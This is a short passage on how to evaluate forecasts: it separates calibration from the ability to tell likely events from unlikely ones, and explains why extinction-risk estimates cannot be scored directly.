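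Researchers should also check whether people gave higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that did not. Someone who gives every event a 30% chance will be right on average if 30% of them happen, but can't tell a likely event from an unlikely one. If dislike raised people's estimates for every harmful event by the same amount, their average estimate would rise, but they would be no better at telling which events were more likely.

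Forecasts are weaker evidence about causes, because poor reasoning could produce both a bad forecast and a strong feeling. They also can't directly test beliefs about extinction. If the chance of extinction next year is 0.1%, the chance of surviving the year is 99.9%, and if it is 1%, the chance of surviving is 99%, so survival would barely favour the lower estimate. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. A good record of forecasting cyberattacks and layoffs would be some reason to take a person's extinction estimate more seriously, but the skill may not carry over to an event that has never occurred.
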